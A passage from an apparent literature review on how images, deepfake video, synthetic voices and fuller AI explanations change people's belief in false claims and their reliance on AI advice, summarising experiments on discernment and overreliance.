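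These false beliefs were tentative, since an average near 4, the middle of the scale, means that people were unsure. Only one of the four false statements in the questionnaire gained belief, and it closely resembled the claim in the altered clips participants had just watched. The cheapfake also contained some of von der Leyen's real words about Christian refugees being welcome, so some viewers may have drawn a fair inference from a misleading edit. No group read the story as text alone, so the same words in print might have had the same effect.

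### Realistic images beside false headlines

If an image makes a false claim more believable, its quality should matter. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans 40 headlines, each paired with an image. Twenty were true headlines with real photographs. For the other 20, the researchers took AI-generated images from an online forum and wrote false headlines to match them. Participants first saw each image alone and rated how realistic and how surprising it was. Then they saw the headline and rated how much evidence the image gave for it. Later they saw all the pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10.

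Each extra point in an image's realism rating was associated with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point in its rating for evidence strength with 0.29 points more. An image rated five points higher on both scales would therefore be associated with about three points more belief, a large difference. Ratings of how surprising the image was had no association with belief once the analysis accounted for the other two ratings.

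However, nobody assigned realistic images to some headlines and crude ones to others. Realistic images may tend to show ordinary scenes, and headlines about ordinary scenes are easier to believe with or without a picture. Participants also rated the strength of the evidence after reading the headline, so those who already found the headline plausible may have rated the image more generously. Without a text-only group, the experiment cannot show that even the best images made people believe a headline more than they would have without an image.

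Guo and colleagues then recruited another 150 participants to test whether examining the images had protected people. These participants rated their belief in the same pairs without rating the images first.

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the images first | 4.14 | 4.81 | 0.67 |
| Did not rate the images | 4.41 | 4.78 | 0.37 |

People who had rated the images believed false headlines less than those who had not, but believed true headlines about as much. Better discernment would produce this pattern, and would be more useful than a general warning that made people doubt everything. But the two groups came from separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways. Those who rated the images had also seen every headline once before. Repetition usually makes claims more believable, which would have raised belief in the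 false headlines, but a second reading also gives people more time to think, which could have lowered it.

How headlines were paired with images limits what the study can show about AI assistants. Every false headline had a generated image and every true one had a real photograph, so participants could do well just by spotting the generated images. That strategy would fail with an assistant that draws a diagram for a true claim or puts a real photograph beside a false one.

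### Clues in the recording itself

Richer media may also make errors easier to catch. A mistake in the voice, lips, face or timing can expose a fake video, whereas someone reading a written quotation has only the words to judge. Groh and colleagues tested this with 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. They told 501 people that half were fake and presented each speech in one of several formats. In a later experiment, 200 others saw, heard or read speeches and wrote down whatever came to mind, and the researchers counted how often they raised a suspicion of fakery unprompted.

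| | Correct when asked | Fakes suspected unprompted | Real speeches suspected unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 81% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 32.4% | 6% |

People reading transcripts did little better than guessing, while people watching video with sound did very well. Those watching silent video scored in between, at 64%, so much of the gain came from the voice. Unlike the photographs in the truthiness experiments, the recordings improved discernment, with viewers better than readers at both accepting the real speeches and rejecting the fakes. This contradicts the premise that added media let more errors pass when people are judging whether a politician really gave a speech.

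However, when people had not been asked to look for fakes, about two-thirds of the fakes aroused no suspicion, even with video. An overseer who expects some evidence to be fake is in a better position than someone scrolling through a feed.

These results depend on flaws in the fakes, and the advantage shrank within the same paper. When Groh and colleagues replaced the voice actors with 2023 text-to-speech software, accuracy on the fake videos fell from 83% to 72%. In a larger experiment with the newer fakes, video with sound beat transcripts by about 15 percentage points, roughly half the earlier gap. Participants in that experiment also weren't told what share of the items were fake and got no feedback after each answer, so better voices may not fully explain the smaller gap.

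Another of their experiments comes closer to what happens when someone adds a genuine picture to something false. The researchers took real speeches and replaced the president's voice with an actor's in half of them. The 206 participants judged some speeches from sound alone and others with the genuine footage added. They were right about 80% of the time either way, but the footage made them readier to say "genuine". They accepted an actor's voice as the president's in about 15% of trials with sound alone and 25% with footage, and they accepted the president's own voice in about 76% and 84%. By the formulas for signal detection, their ability to tell the voices apart (d′) stayed at about 1.7, while their threshold for saying "genuine" (c) fell from about 0.2 to −0.2.

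### Newer generators

Groh and colleagues used fakes that altered existing footage of two very familiar men. Current generators can produce a whole scene from a written description or a single photograph, and people find these scenes much harder to recognise as fake.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 Americans in November 2025 with everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, alongside matching real footage. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, with an average sensitivity (d′) of 0.66 and almost no bias towards either answer (c was close to zero). Their average confidence in their verdicts, 64%, was close to their accuracy, but they overrated themselves relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Participants who were overconfident in their individual verdicts were more inclined to call clips human-made and to share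 them.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar average of 60% among 87 people, but results differed widely by the method used to make the clips. People recognised as AI-generated 79% of the clips made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those Veo 3 made from a written description. They accepted 64% of the real clips as real and 57% of the Veo 3 clips. If half the clips a person saw were real and half were like these Veo 3 clips, a clip that looked real would be real only about 53% of the time. The test included only six Veo 3 clips, so the exact figure means little, but in that test looking real was very weak evidence that a clip was real.

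Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave nine video generators the opening frames of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies and had them invent what happened next. Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as generated, but only 52.9% of those from closed-source generators. For Seedance 2.0, one of the closed-source generators, the figure was 40.7%. For 633 generated clips, all five reviewers answered "real". Because the opening frames are real, recognising the place they show does not confirm that the rest of the clip is real.

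These results do not by themselves show that video has become harder to judge than text. None of the three studies had a text group, and the transcript readers in Groh's experiment scored only 57%, so 60% on video may be no worse than accuracy on text. The newer clips in the experiments by Xue and by Sarfraz were also silent, although sound had been the best clue to the older fakes. Chen and Goh (2026) found in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* that successful judgments of deepfake videos often combined cues from appearance and voice with intuition, so silent tests may understate what viewers can do.

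People may keep giving video the extra belief that Wittenberg and colleagues measured even after the reason for it has gone. Realistic fakes will then benefit as much as genuine recordings. If people stop giving video this extra belief, fakes will benefit less, but genuine recordings will lose some of their value as evidence. Two studies show signs of that loss. In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, people called about half of the real nature footage AI-generated. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that 1,768 people were less accurate on real recordings of speech than on most kinds of fake. An overseer who responds to convincing fakes by distrusting all recordings will catch more fakes, but will also reject good evidence that an AI system offers for a true claim.

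Software doesn't yet solve the problem. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) compared existing detectors on conversations with people and with AI agents, and found that they did worse on audio and video than on text. The best text detector had an error rate of 8%, the best audio detector 23% and the best video detector 33%, measured at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it raises false alarms. This may be because the audio and video detectors were out of date, since the agents' output differed from the recordings in earlier datasets. Liang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini on the 633 clips that had fooled every human reviewer. It scored about 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

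Labels are another possible remedy. *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI labels, fact-check labels and notes from other users on generated images in an experiment with 1,018 people in the Netherlands. The experiment measured how credible people found the image and whether they believed the claim it illustrated. Labelling had limited impact overall, though users' notes worked best on false posts about immigration.

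### Seeing the same image again

Familiarity can also make an image seem more genuine. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people real and AI-generated images. The participants later saw some of these images again, mixed with new ones, and judged whether each showed something real. They found the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether the images were real or AI-generated.

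Repetition is not evidence of authenticity, so the repetition effect resembles the looser standard in the example of the thousand claims. It also seems more dependable than the truthiness effect. King-Nyberg found that photographs helped some claims and hurt others, whereas the effect of repetition varied little from image to image. Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?* reports that the effect was stronger among sceptical participants and suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition. A simpler explanation is that people who start with low ratings have more room to raise them.

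An assistant could easily show the same generated picture in an answer, a follow-up and a final summary for no persuasive purpose, and the user may find it more convincing by the end than at first. But participants in the experiment judged only the images, so it is only a guess that this familiarity would also make a claim beside the picture more convincing.

### Charts

A chart can support a general claim, which a single recording usually can't, because it can summarize the results of a thousand patients or a hundred pots of beans. Charts are therefore better suited as evidence for many of the questions people ask an assistant, and perhaps more persuasive.

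In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2016) reported that people were more likely to believe a claim about a new drug when they saw a simple graph that repeated information already in the text. About 97% of those who saw the graph believed the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of those who read only the text. Tal and Wansink proposed that the graph was persuasive because people associate graphs with science.

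As with the brain images, the effect did not replicate well. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) reports four replications with 623 people in total. Adding a chart that repeated information in the text made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less. Dragicevic and Jansen concluded that the chart probably did help readers understand how well the drug worked, but only slightly.

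Both papers tested charts that agreed with the text. Catching an error in an AI-made chart is a different task, and skill at spotting fake video is unlikely to help with it. A stiff mouth may reveal a deepfake, but a bar at the wrong height looks normal because software draws invented numbers as neatly as measured ones. If the text also gives the numbers, a careful reader can compare the two and may catch a mistake they would have missed in the text alone. If the numbers appear only in the chart, the reader has to find the data behind it or know enough about the subject to see that the result is implausible. A cook can't tell from the chart of the slow cooker reaching boiling point within an hour whether anybody measured the temperature, but one who knows how slowly the low setting heats would doubt the result.

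## Answers that are heard rather than read

A cook who doubts the slow cooker chart can look at it again. If the assistant instead says aloud that dried beans can go straight into the pot, the cook can check only their memory of the sentence. In the experiments on presidential speeches, sound helped people because the voice contained clues that a recording was fake. An assistant's voice sounds the same whether its answer is right or wrong, so any effect it has on belief must have another cause.

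### A voice that seems human and words that disappear

One possible cause is that a voice makes a system seem more like a person. Attributing human qualities to things that aren't human is called anthropomorphism. A related measure, social presence, is how strongly someone feels they are dealing with an intelligent being. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to try to tell the truth. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* that people extend this expectation to machines that converse.

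Two studies give the general idea some support. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found, in more than 2,000 exchanges between people and language models, that people who thought a model warm and empathetic also tended to find it more human-like and trust it more. *From Voice to Valor* (Liu and Wei, 2026) reports early results from a two-week experiment in which 125 students talked to an AI companion every day. A human-like voice made the companion seem more intelligent.

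If people believe spoken answers because the voice seems human, they should accept more claims, both true and false, and their discernment should stay about the same. They might also check less, since looking up what somebody has just told you can feel rude or unnecessary. Jun, Meng and Johar (2017), whom Anderl and colleagues cite, found that people checked fewer facts when they felt that others were present, but those experiments involved the presence of other people, not an AI voice.

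The other possible cause is that a spoken answer is harder to go back over. A reader can slow down at a difficult sentence, skip to the number that matters, or compare the end of an answer with the beginning, while a listener has to rely on memory or find the right place in a recording. The University of Tübingen's *Hearing or Reading* describes an answer about appendicitis that listed the most common symptoms and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. A reader who pauses at the second sentence can look back and see the contradiction, but a listener may already be paying attention to the third sentence.

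This explanation predicts worse discernment, but only for some errors. Someone who knows that an adult has 206 bones will notice a wrong number as easily when listening as when reading, but a contradiction between two sentences should be harder to notice when listening. Acceptance could rise or fall, because a listener who can't follow a good argument may reject it. One form of verification effort is rereading, which is impossible with speech that has no transcript. It is less clear whether listeners would also open fewer outside sources. They might open more if they know they missed something.

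### The same words from a smart speaker and a search engine

*Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) reports the most direct comparison of spoken and written answers. It covers two preregistered experiments in Germany, the second a replication of the first, with 399 and 398 participants. The researchers told half the participants they would see results from a new search engine, and the other half they would hear results from a new smart speaker. The search engine's answers looked like the short snippets on a results page. The speaker's answers used exactly the same wording, in a voice made with Amazon's Alexa.

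Each person judged six answers. Two concerned health risks such as e-cigarettes, two gave simple facts, and two gave advice. One answer in each pair was accurate and the other contained false information, such as a recommendation to feed a wolf. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer.

Listeners found the answers more credible than readers did (5.66 versus 5.44 in the first experiment and 5.75 versus 5.54 in the second). Both differences were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The table shows results for accurate and inaccurate answers separately.

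| | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| Experiment 1, speech | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 2, text | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 2, speech | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

Both groups preferred the accurate answers, but listeners distinguished them less sharply from the inaccurate ones.

The figures for the first experiment seem to contain an error. The average rating for accurate answers is the same for text and speech, which doesn't fit the overall averages of 5.44 for text and 5.66 for speech. The paper's statistical model implies averages for accurate answers of 5.73 in text and 5.85 in speech, which do fit. It also implies that accurate answers were rated higher than inaccurate ones by 0.57 points in text and 0.36 in speech. With these figures, the two experiments agree closely that speech added about 0.1 points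 to the ratings of accurate answers and about 0.3 points to those of inaccurate ones.

So listeners seem to have been a little more willing to believe answers in general, and also worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The rating scale may explain part of the second effect. Accurate answers already averaged nearly 6 out of 7, and a person who would have given a written answer 7 couldn't rate a spoken one any higher. If speech made every answer equally more believable, ratings would therefore rise mostly for the inaccurate ones.

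The earlier example of a thousand claims gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the shift in ratings carried over directly to true-or-false verdicts, hearing the claims instead of reading them would raise acceptance from 80% to about 83% for true claims and from 40% to about 49% for false ones. The listener would accept nine more false claims and about 26 more true ones, and d′ would fall from 1.1 to about 1.0. This is somewhat worse than the effect of a decorative photograph, but small compared with both groups' tendency to rate inaccurate answers highly, since even readers gave them more than 5 out of 7.

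Gaiser and Utz also varied whether each answer credited a reputable source, such as a public broadcaster, a weak one, such as a lifestyle magazine, or none. In the first experiment, readers marked down an answer with no source about as much as one with a weak source, while listeners rated it as highly as one with a reputable source. This suggested that people overlook a missing source when they listen. But the difference did not replicate in the second experiment, where readers didn't mark down unsourced answers either (5.58, against 5.60 with a reputable source).

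Listeners behaved the same way both times, and that may matter more in practice. Leaving out the source did not lower the smart speaker's credibility ratings, perhaps because people don't expect a smart speaker to name one. Judging by these ratings, a company that wanted its spoken answers to seem credible would have had no reason to name its sources, even though listeners need a source to check the answer.

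Gaiser and Utz predicted that people who found a topic relevant to their own lives would respond more to accuracy, but in the first experiment these people responded less.

A weakness of the design is that the name of the device changed along with the format. People who heard an answer thought it came from a smart speaker, and people who read it thought it came from a search engine. Most people have seen plenty of bad search results and may doubt a snippet out of habit. A smart speaker usually gives one answer, which listeners may take to be the best available. An experiment could separate the effect of reputation from the effect of sound by having a search engine read its results aloud, or a smart speaker show its answers on a screen. Participants also only rated the answers, so the experiments can't show whether listeners would have checked the advice about the wolf before acting on it.

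### Typed conversation as a middle case

Anderl and colleagues, a team that includes Utz, added a third format. They assigned British participants, 556 in one experiment and 666 in another, to what looked like a Wikipedia article, a screen recording of ChatGPT typing its answer, or a video of Alexa speaking. The content was identical across formats. Half of the answers were accurate, and the rest contained two to four errors, which were either false facts or contradictions. One answer correctly recommended making loud noises on meeting a wolf, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing you.

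In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when Alexa spoke them than when they read them as an encyclopedia article. The results for typed chat were less consistent. In the first experiment, people did worse with Alexa than with typed chat, and their performance did not differ reliably between typed chat and the article. In the second, they did worse with typed chat than with the article, and about as well with typed chat as with Alexa.

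The most relevant comparison for AI assistants is between spoken and typed answers from the same sort of system, and the evidence on it is split. Some of the apparent effect of speech in Gaiser and Utz's experiments may be an effect of conversation, which also occurs with chatbots that answer in writing.

The second experiment also gave half of the participants generic versions, without the names Wikipedia, ChatGPT or Alexa, to test whether brands explained the results. Removing the names made no detectable difference. Participants could still tell an encyclopedia from a voice assistant, so the reputation of each type of source could have influenced them. That seems unlikely, because they rated online encyclopedias in general as the most trustworthy of the three but found the encyclopedia's answers less credible than Alexa's. Perhaps they held an encyclopedia to a higher standard and judged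 its errors more harshly.

Anderl and colleagues also asked people about the experience of reading or listening.

| | Sense of an intelligent being (1–7) | Ease of understanding (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, article | 2.49 | 5.97 | 85.9 |
| Experiment 1, typed chat | 3.72 | 5.95 | 85.1 |
| Experiment 1, voice | 3.41 | 5.61 | 86.9 |
| Experiment 2, article | 2.56 | 5.90 | 72.8 |
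| Experiment 2, typed chat | 3.53 | 5.77 | 75.2 |
| Experiment 2, voice | 3.26 | 5.45 | 77.5 |

Typed chat gave people at least as strong a sense of an intelligent being as Alexa did, so a human-seeming voice can't easily explain why discernment was worse with Alexa than with typed chat in the first experiment. Being unable to reread is a more likely explanation. The sense of a conversation partner might explain why discernment was at some point worse with each of them than with an article. People also found speech harder to understand than either kind of text. Since people tend to believe what they process easily, this difficulty should have made Alexa less convincing, and some other influence must have outweighed it.

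Listeners reported as much mental effort as readers did. If they really were missing more errors, they were not aware of trying less hard, so advice to "listen carefully" might not help them much.

Only about 7% of those recruited admitted to looking up the information online, and the share did not differ reliably between formats. The researchers excluded these people from the results, as planned. With so few people checking, the comparison could have missed a real difference. People whose payment doesn't depend on being right also have little reason to look anything up.

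The experiments also used few topics, six in the first and four in the second. Anderl and colleagues dropped the question about bones from the second experiment after people who got it in speech or typed chat found the inaccurate answer slightly more credible than the accurate one. They also dropped the wolf topic because people found it less credible than the others. These changes may partly explain why the comparison with typed chat came out differently. People rated whole answers, which mixed false facts with contradictions, so we can't tell from these data whether contradictions in particular were harder to notice in speech. That would be the clearest sign that the problem is being unable to reread.

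### Adding a voice to words on the screen

Another way to separate the two causes is to keep the text on the screen and add a voice. Users can then reread everything, so any change in belief must come from something other than the words disappearing. Cohn and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, with 2,165 American adults. Each person asked a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the answers in a chat window, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

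After each answer, people rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it with other sources. The voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate. It did not change people's ratings of risk or whether they said they would check the answers. At the end of the session, it had not affected how trustworthy they found the system overall.

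People seem able to keep the same general opinion of a chatbot while becoming more inclined to believe what it has just told them. Someone who measured only trust in the system would therefore have concluded that the voice had no effect. Similarly, participants in Anderl and colleagues' study rated encyclopedias highly as a source but believed Alexa's answers more.

Having a voice read an answer raised its perceived accuracy only slightly. The difference between answers about careers and answers about medication was more than three times as large. The voice also had only about half its usual effect on answers about medication, where a mistake could do the most harm. The published estimate looks too precise. Its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.004, while the standard errors for perceived risk and intention to check are 0.03 and 0.04. All three estimates come from the same people,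 and nothing in the design explains such a difference. If the correct standard error is close to the other two, the effect is probably still real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figures imply.

The experiment can't show whether the voice affected how well people told true answers from false ones, because the researchers didn't deliberately include false ones. The answers were apparently all meant to be correct, but at least one gave the height of Hyperion, the world's tallest known tree, as 344 feet instead of about 380. One accidental error isn't enough to measure whether people catch errors. If the other answers were correct, most of the extra belief was in true claims.

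The result could also be due to repetition rather than a human-seeming voice. People who both read and heard an answer received it twice, and King-Nyberg's photograph experiments suggested that repetition alone can make a claim more believable. A fair test would show the text-only group the same sentence twice, or have an obviously mechanical voice read it to some people.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations in the same kind of experiment, with 1,530 American adults. Those aged 18 to 26 judged the system less human-like and its answers less accurate than older people did. Adding speech to text raised perceived accuracy by a similar amount in every generation, including the youngest. Because the design is so similar to the 2024 one, the paper is more useful as evidence about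 age than as independent confirmation of the effect of speech.

### Talking to a real assistant

In all these experiments, people judged answers the researchers had prepared. Real users choose their own questions and can interrupt or ask for a repeat or a reason. Studies that let people do this have found that they trust spoken answers no more, or only slightly more, than written ones.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Trust by Interface*, connected GPT-4 to a text chat page, an Amazon Echo Dot and a home-made robot with a speaker inside. Sixteen people used all three to look up health questions, such as what causes memory loss, and could ask follow-up questions. Their trust in the information did not differ significantly between text and speech, although they trusted the robot less than the text page. Because the robot has a body, its voice should, if anything, seem more human than the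 Echo Dot's, so this result is some evidence against the idea that seeming human always increases belief. But the robot may have looked unreliable because it was home-made. With only 16 people, the study could also easily have missed an effect of the size that Gaiser and Utz found.

Tessitore and colleagues had people work through story-based tasks with ChatGPT by text or by voice. Using voice made no significant difference to how truthful people found the system or how much they doubted its accuracy. People who had spoken with it reported more trust in technology in general (p = 0.019), but a single result of that strength in a nine-question questionnaire is weak evidence.

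Both studies measured trust, and neither counted how many errors people caught. They therefore provide some evidence that a voice doesn't make people much more credulous, but little evidence about how well listeners tell true claims from false ones.

Sundar and colleagues (2021), as described by Gaiser and Utz, found a contrary result for messages between people. They compared text, audio and video in a messaging app and found video the most credible, with no significant difference between audio and text. Sundar's MAIN model allows for this. One reason may be that these messages already come from a person, so a voice can't make the sender seem more human. But spoken words still disappear once heard, which should have affected credibility unless the messages were short enough to remember.

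In *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, Shi and Xue (2026) studied people working with an assistant on tasks whose results had to follow rules. In their pilot study, people who worked by voice produced significantly worse results than people who typed. The voice users gave their instructions in fragments and engaged less deliberately with the task. The gap between how much people trusted the assistant and how good the output was also seemed wider with voice, and people who knew the subject seemed less affected, but neither finding was conclusive.

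Shi and Xue propose that talking feels so easy that people mistake the ease for careful thought. Their pilot can't yet establish this, because voice users spoke their instructions as well as hearing the replies, and a rambling request can spoil a result even if the person listens perfectly. Overseers could avoid the damage by typing their instructions and listening to the reports, but only if it comes from dictating rather than listening.

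Voice assistants can make false claims that listeners may fail to notice. In 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for false news stories, and both spoke them in the style of a broadcast. ChatGPT produced a radio segment about a supposed leak showing that France was preparing for war. NewsGuard did not test whether listeners believed the stories.

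### Difficult messages and poor sound

Gaiser and Utz used short, simple answers. An older experiment suggests that the advantage of speech may reverse when the material is hard. In *Communication modality as a determinant of message persuasiveness and message comprehensibility*, Chaiken and Eagly (1976) gave people an easy or a difficult version of a persuasive message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The easy version was most persuasive on video, less on audio and least in writing. The difficult version was more persuasive and better understood in writing than in either recorded form.

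This fits the idea that listeners can't go back over what they've heard. When the message was easy, they didn't need to, and the appeal of a live speaker could make it more persuasive. When it was hard, listeners who couldn't follow it had less reason to agree. Participants in Gaiser and Utz's experiments heard only a few simple sentences at a time, so their situation was much like that of people given the easy message.

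An overseer is more likely to face difficult material, such as a long explanation of why a piece of code is safe. Hearing the explanation might make the overseer less inclined to accept it, but an overseer who can't follow an argument can't tell whether it is good, and so would reject correct work too. Chaiken and Eagly measured persuasion and understanding, not whether people could find flaws, so how speech affects people's ability to catch errors in difficult material is still a guess.

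Sound quality matters too. For *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), Newman and Schwarz played people recordings of scientists with good or poor audio. They report that listeners thought less of both the research and the researcher when the sound was poor, although the words were the same. Poor audio makes listening harder, and people apparently blamed the scientist for the difficulty.

Commercial assistants speak in a clean, steady voice, so poor sound rarely gives people a spurious reason to doubt them. Listeners would then tend to trust an assistant over a human colleague with a bad microphone, even if the colleague were right. Sound quality should make little difference to which of an assistant's answers they trust, because its true and false answers are equally clear.

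### Transcripts, links and warnings

A transcript seems like the obvious way to make a spoken answer easier to check. A listener can look back at the list of symptoms and see that the next sentence contradicts it. People who use both formats value this. One participant interviewed by Sun and colleagues said that text let them go back and see exactly what to ask about next, and another mentioned sending written answers to friends and professionals. A patient can forward a paragraph to a doctor far more easily than they can recount a conversation from memory.

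A transcript lets people reread a spoken answer, but it doesn't make the voice seem less human, so how much it would help depends on why people believe speech. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, everybody had the full text in front of them, and the voice still made answers seem more accurate. A transcript may also help less when it appears as one side of a conversation than when the same words are laid out as a document. In the second experiment by Anderl and colleagues, people using a typed chat distinguished accurate from inaccurate answers less well than readers of an article did, even though the chat also left the words on the screen.

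A transcript also helps only if the listener reads it. The cook chopping onions chose to listen because their eyes and hands were busy, so a transcript on a phone across the kitchen won't help them. An overseer at a desk can read one more easily, and an employer could require them to do so before approving anything. To test whether transcripts help, researchers could give one group speech, another speech with a transcript, and a third the transcript alone, with the same planted errors in each. They would need to record which errors people catch and whether they look back at the text. If people given both versions only listen, they should do no better than those given speech alone.

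Links to sources would let people check more than the wording, but some people distrust them. In *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses*, Kang and Rau (2025) tested seven ways for a voice assistant to present its responses, using combinations of pictures, text and hyperlinks. A hidden researcher played the assistant for 300 people, divided equally into children, younger adults and older adults. Younger adults generally trusted every version. Older adults trusted pictures and text more but were wary of hyperlinks because of online scams. Children also distrusted hyperlinks, largely because their parents had warned them, and combining text with a link lowered their trust further.

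This wariness of links is a sensible defence against scams, but it could discourage people from using the one part of an answer that leads to independent evidence. It also makes trust a poor measure of a design's quality, because a version with links might get lower ratings than one without them even if it is easier to check.

Some researchers want to build checking into the assistant. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a notice from the German research institute where Gaiser worked, summarises Gaiser's doctoral thesis on smart speakers. Gaiser found that users like the convenience and rarely question the answers, and suggests interactive functions for verifying them. These would work only if people used them, which may be hard to achieve, since only about 7% of Anderl's participants looked anything up.

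Software could also analyse spoken answers for the user. Hartwig, Sandler and Reuter (2024) built a program that checks voice messages for 35 possible signs of misinformation, from individual words to features of the sound, and asked people how useful and understandable they found these signs. Those opinions don't show whether listeners with such a program would catch more false claims. Features of the sound are also less promising for detecting misinformation from an AI assistant than in a rumour sent to a group chat. A person spreading a rumour may sound agitated, but an assistant can recommend the slow cooker in the same calm voice it uses for everything else, so a program would have to examine the claim about the beans.

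## Whether people reject wrong AI advice when it comes with images or sound

Most of the speech experiments asked people how credible an answer seemed, but what people do may not match their ratings. A cook might rate the slow cooker answer five out of seven and still boil the beans to be safe. Experiments on AI advice record the decision. A person looks at a case, the system recommends an answer, and the person either follows or overrides it.

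Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If a question has only two possible answers, these are the only ways to be correct, so the rate of appropriate reliance equals the share of correct decisions. When people accept advice more readily, that share can rise even though they catch fewer errors, because most systems are right more often than they are wrong.

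### Pricing used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or assessed a used car before, but none were dealers or appraisers. Each saw 16 real listings with photographs, specifications and a price, along with GPT-5.1's assessment of the price. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

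GPT-5.1 had judged every car once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the judgment based on both, and participants were split into four groups that differed in what else they saw.

| What the AI showed | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
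| Combined verdict, explained in writing | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People made the correct decision five percentage points more often with the fullest display than with the plainest. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 750 of them right, they followed about 72 more of the right ones and rejected about 21 fewer of the wrong ones. If following the AI counts as answering "true", the signal detection measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, d′, rose from about 0.3 to 0.4. The measure of bias, c, moved from −0.3 to −0.6, which means people had mostly become more willing to agree.

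They would have scored still higher, 75%, by agreeing with the AI every time, but they would have caught none of its errors. Across the four groups, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This is a common result. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whom Mishra and colleagues cite, reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

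The fullest display would do harm if the AI were wrong often enough. Suppose the AI is right in a share p of cases and people go on following and overriding at the same rates. The fullest display gains 9.6 percentage points on right advice (77.4 − 67.8) and loses 8.4 on wrong advice (43.8 − 35.4), so the change in correct decisions is

9.6p − 8.4(1 − p)

This equals zero when p is 8.4/18, or about 47%. If the AI is right less often than that, people make worse decisions with the fullest display than with the plainest.

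Nobody would knowingly use a system that is right 47% of the time on a question with two answers, because a coin flip does better. But a system that is good on average can still be bad at one kind of case. If it priced ordinary hatchbacks well but got most vintage cars wrong, the fuller display would make people worse at judging vintage cars even as their overall score went up.

The sum also treats both mistakes as equally bad. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the fullest display prevents about 3.4 wrong rejections for each extra piece of wrong advice that people accept. It therefore does harm overall if accepting wrong advice is more than 3.4 times as bad as rejecting good advice. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, that threshold is about 22 times. Passing up a fairly priced car may cost a buyer about as much as overpaying for another, but missing a tumour could easily be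 more than 22 times as bad as taking an unnecessary second look.

The loss on wrong advice is the less certain half of this calculation. Each person saw only about four wrong verdicts, and a test across all four groups found no reliable difference in how often people overrode them (p = 0.22). When the groups were combined in pairs, showing the separate verdicts raised how often people followed right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered how often they overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically reliable, and they put the break-even point for separate verdicts at 55%. Explanations increased how often people followed right advice by about as much, but the drop in overriding wrong advice was small and not statistically reliable (40.0% to 37.7%), so their break-even point would be nearer 33%.

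All four groups had the same photographs of the same cars and differed in how much the AI wrote about them, so these results don't show that pictures mislead people.

### When two verdicts agree

The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the photo-based verdict and the specification-based verdict agreed.

| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
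| Verdicts agreed and visible | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts disagreed and visible | 69.4% | 46.7% |

The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the advice was correct, yet people who could see it caught a third fewer errors.

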